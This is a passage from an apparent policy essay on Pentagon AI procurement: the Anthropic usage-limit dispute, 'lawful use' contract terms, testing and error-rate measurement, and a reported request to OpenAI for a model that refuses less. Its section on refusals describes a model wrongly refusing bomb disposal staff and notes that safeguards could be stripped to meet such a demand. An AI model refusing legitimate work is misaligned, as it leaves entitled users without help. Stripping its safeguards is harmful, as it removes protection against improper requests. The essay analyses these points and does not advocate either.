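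Negotiations with Anthropic broke down in February. The Pentagon reached deals with xAI and OpenAI that month, and later labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier the government considers a security danger. In April, a federal court refused to lift the label while the case continued, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. The May agreements left Anthropic out, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that they followed the collapse of the Anthropic deal. Warren also cites a report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The two sides were still in court in July.

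The May agreements allow "lawful operational use". Anthropic had opposed similar wording, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing laws leave gaps, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Warren agrees and points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it.

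The Pentagon has good reasons to dislike limits set by a supplier. A company could object to a lawful operation already under way, and voters can't remove the company's leaders. Starr wanted society's decision-makers to set risk thresholds. He might have been uneasy about Anthropic deciding which weapons an elected government may build, but he might not have trusted the Pentagon to decide either.

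The dispute also complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that AI companies have loosened defense standards, because here the company wanted the stricter limit and the military customer wanted to remove it.

A limit on use can partly make up for missing evidence. If nobody has shown that a model can tell a military truck from an ambulance, keeping it out of autonomous weapons at least prevents one kind of disaster. A customer who wants the limit removed could offer a substitute, such as a test that the weapon must pass before use, but the announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention any substitute.

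The phrase "any lawful use" also makes an acceptance test harder to write. The Army can specify how often its air-defense software must classify missiles correctly, but nobody can specify a failure rate for everything the law allows. The Pentagon could sign a broad contract and write a separate test for each job, which is roughly what Congress has asked for in section 1533. Until those tests are written, the contract lets the military use a model for jobs without establishing that the model can do them reliably.

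### A request for fewer refusals

The Pentagon has also reportedly asked OpenAI for a model that refuses fewer requests. The official notice of the May agreements contains nothing about such a model, and without the wording of the request, outsiders can't tell which refusals the Pentagon objected to.

A model could refuse fewer requests without becoming less safe. A bomb disposal team needs to discuss explosives, and a model that treats the team's questions as if they came from a terrorist is defective for that job. An engineer could turn the complaint into two requirements. The model must answer at least 99% of legitimate questions from bomb disposal staff, and it must refuse at least 99% of a set of requests that the Pentagon considers improper. Testers could check both before the model went into use. If the Pentagon set only the first requirement, OpenAI could meet it by removing all the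 safeguards.

The results in OpenAI's system cards might not apply to a special military version of a model. The cards describe the models OpenAI releases to the public, and retraining a model to refuse less could change its behavior in other ways.

### Signs of renewed testing

The Pentagon has taken some steps toward demanding better evidence. In March 2026, three months after GenAI.mil opened, it put out a request for a system to evaluate AI. The request suggests that the Pentagon may have lacked good tests for the models on its platform. It is still encouraging, because with its own evaluation system the Pentagon could rerun the same tests whenever a company replaced its model, without relying on that company's results.

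The Pentagon has told its buyers to get enough information from suppliers to judge whether a model follows President Trump's order that language models be truthful and admit uncertainty. Congress has pushed back on cuts to the Pentagon's test office. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and by January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 civilian positions it had lost.

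Whoever builds the new tests will have little public research to start from. Only about 2% of the benchmark studies CSIS counted for 2025, or around 160, concerned defense. A team testing how well a model plans a supply route would probably have to create the tasks, collect realistic data and find experienced planners to judge the answers.

The Pentagon has therefore pressed harder for fewer restrictions than for stronger evidence. It excluded a leading developer from its classified networks and went to court over restrictions, but there is no public record of it turning away a model because a supplier's evidence was too weak. It has been strict about data security, where it had established standards and people to apply them. It may be demanding less evidence about accuracy partly because it lacks such standards and people there, in which case better tests could lead it to demand more.

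### How well the case for speed holds up

The case for moving quickly is strongest for the office work that GenAI.mil was first meant to do. A clumsy memo does little harm, and its author can correct it before anyone else sees it. Waiting can also do harm, because staff who can't get an approved tool may paste sensitive text into a consumer chatbot. A secure platform could reduce that risk even if its model makes mistakes.

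The older kind of testing can also be far too slow to help the people deciding whether to field a system. The operational test office published its findings on the medical billing software in February 2025, at least 16 months after the test. By then the software had been running at every major military medical facility for almost a year, and its managers had addressed several of the problems. A company releasing models at OpenAI's recent pace would have replaced its model six times while the testers were writing their report.

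But learning from use works only if somebody finds out what went wrong. In the billing test, the people at the front desk could register patients without seeing the trouble they were causing for others, so asking them whether the software worked would have missed much of the problem. Counts of users and prompts are even less informative, because a wrong answer adds to them just as a right one does.

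The Pentagon could measure how often a model makes serious errors in use, without delaying its launch. If experts checked 3,000 answers drawn at random from GenAI.mil and found no serious errors, the Pentagon could be 95% confident that the serious-error rate was below about 1 in 1,000 for that mix of work. At ten minutes an answer, this would take 500 hours, or about two and a half weeks for five people. The experts would need the original documents, because an omission is hard to spot in a summary alone. The department could repeat the exercise for each new model and publish the rate without revealing the prompts.

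The argument is much weaker for targeting. A missile strike can't be reversed the way an error in a memo can be corrected, and rare errors may not show up until after they have killed someone. The Pentagon's own test results also give reason not to assume that a system works because its developers think it is ready. In fiscal 2025, the operational test office judged only 4 of the 11 systems it could fully assess to be operationally effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Eleven is a small sample, and the office doesn't choose programs at random, but realistic tests still found serious problems in many systems that had already been through years of development.

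Speed and testing conflict less if the amount of testing depends on the job. The Pentagon could use a new model to draft documents from the first day, check a sample of its work during the first month, and keep it away from targeting until it had passed a test written for that purpose. The system safety standard already works this way for other software. GenAI.mil was originally meant for work like drafting, while the classified agreements cover work that could belong in the same category as targeting.

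### How to tell which way the bar is moving

The clearest sign that procurement was raising assurance standards would be a model that failed a test, missed the 30-day target as a result, and stayed out of use until the developer fixed it. A published contract that set a maximum error rate for a specific task would be weaker evidence, since officials might not enforce it. If the Barrier Removal Board waived test requirements for systems that influence the use of force, and nobody replaced those tests, that would show just as clearly that the Pentagon was asking for less evidence than it used to.

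Readers can watch whether the operational test office adds GenAI.mil or Maven to its oversight list, reports on either system, or puts its annual reports back online. Rapid growth in the list would mean little without more staff, because the office has already been responsible for a test and had nobody to send to it.

If the Pentagon wins its dispute with Anthropic over the right to use Claude without the two limits, it could then publish a demanding test for autonomous weapons, which would replace a restriction with evidence. If it publishes no such test, it will have removed a safeguard without replacing it.

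What companies do for their other customers will also matter. A developer that measures error rates for the Pentagon could easily include them in its public system cards, and military buying would then raise the standard for everyone. Or it could sell the Pentagon a version with fewer safeguards and publish nothing about how that version behaves. The assessments of major AI systems that Congress wants by January 2028 should show which is closer to the truth, if the Pentagon completes them and lets someone outside the department read them.
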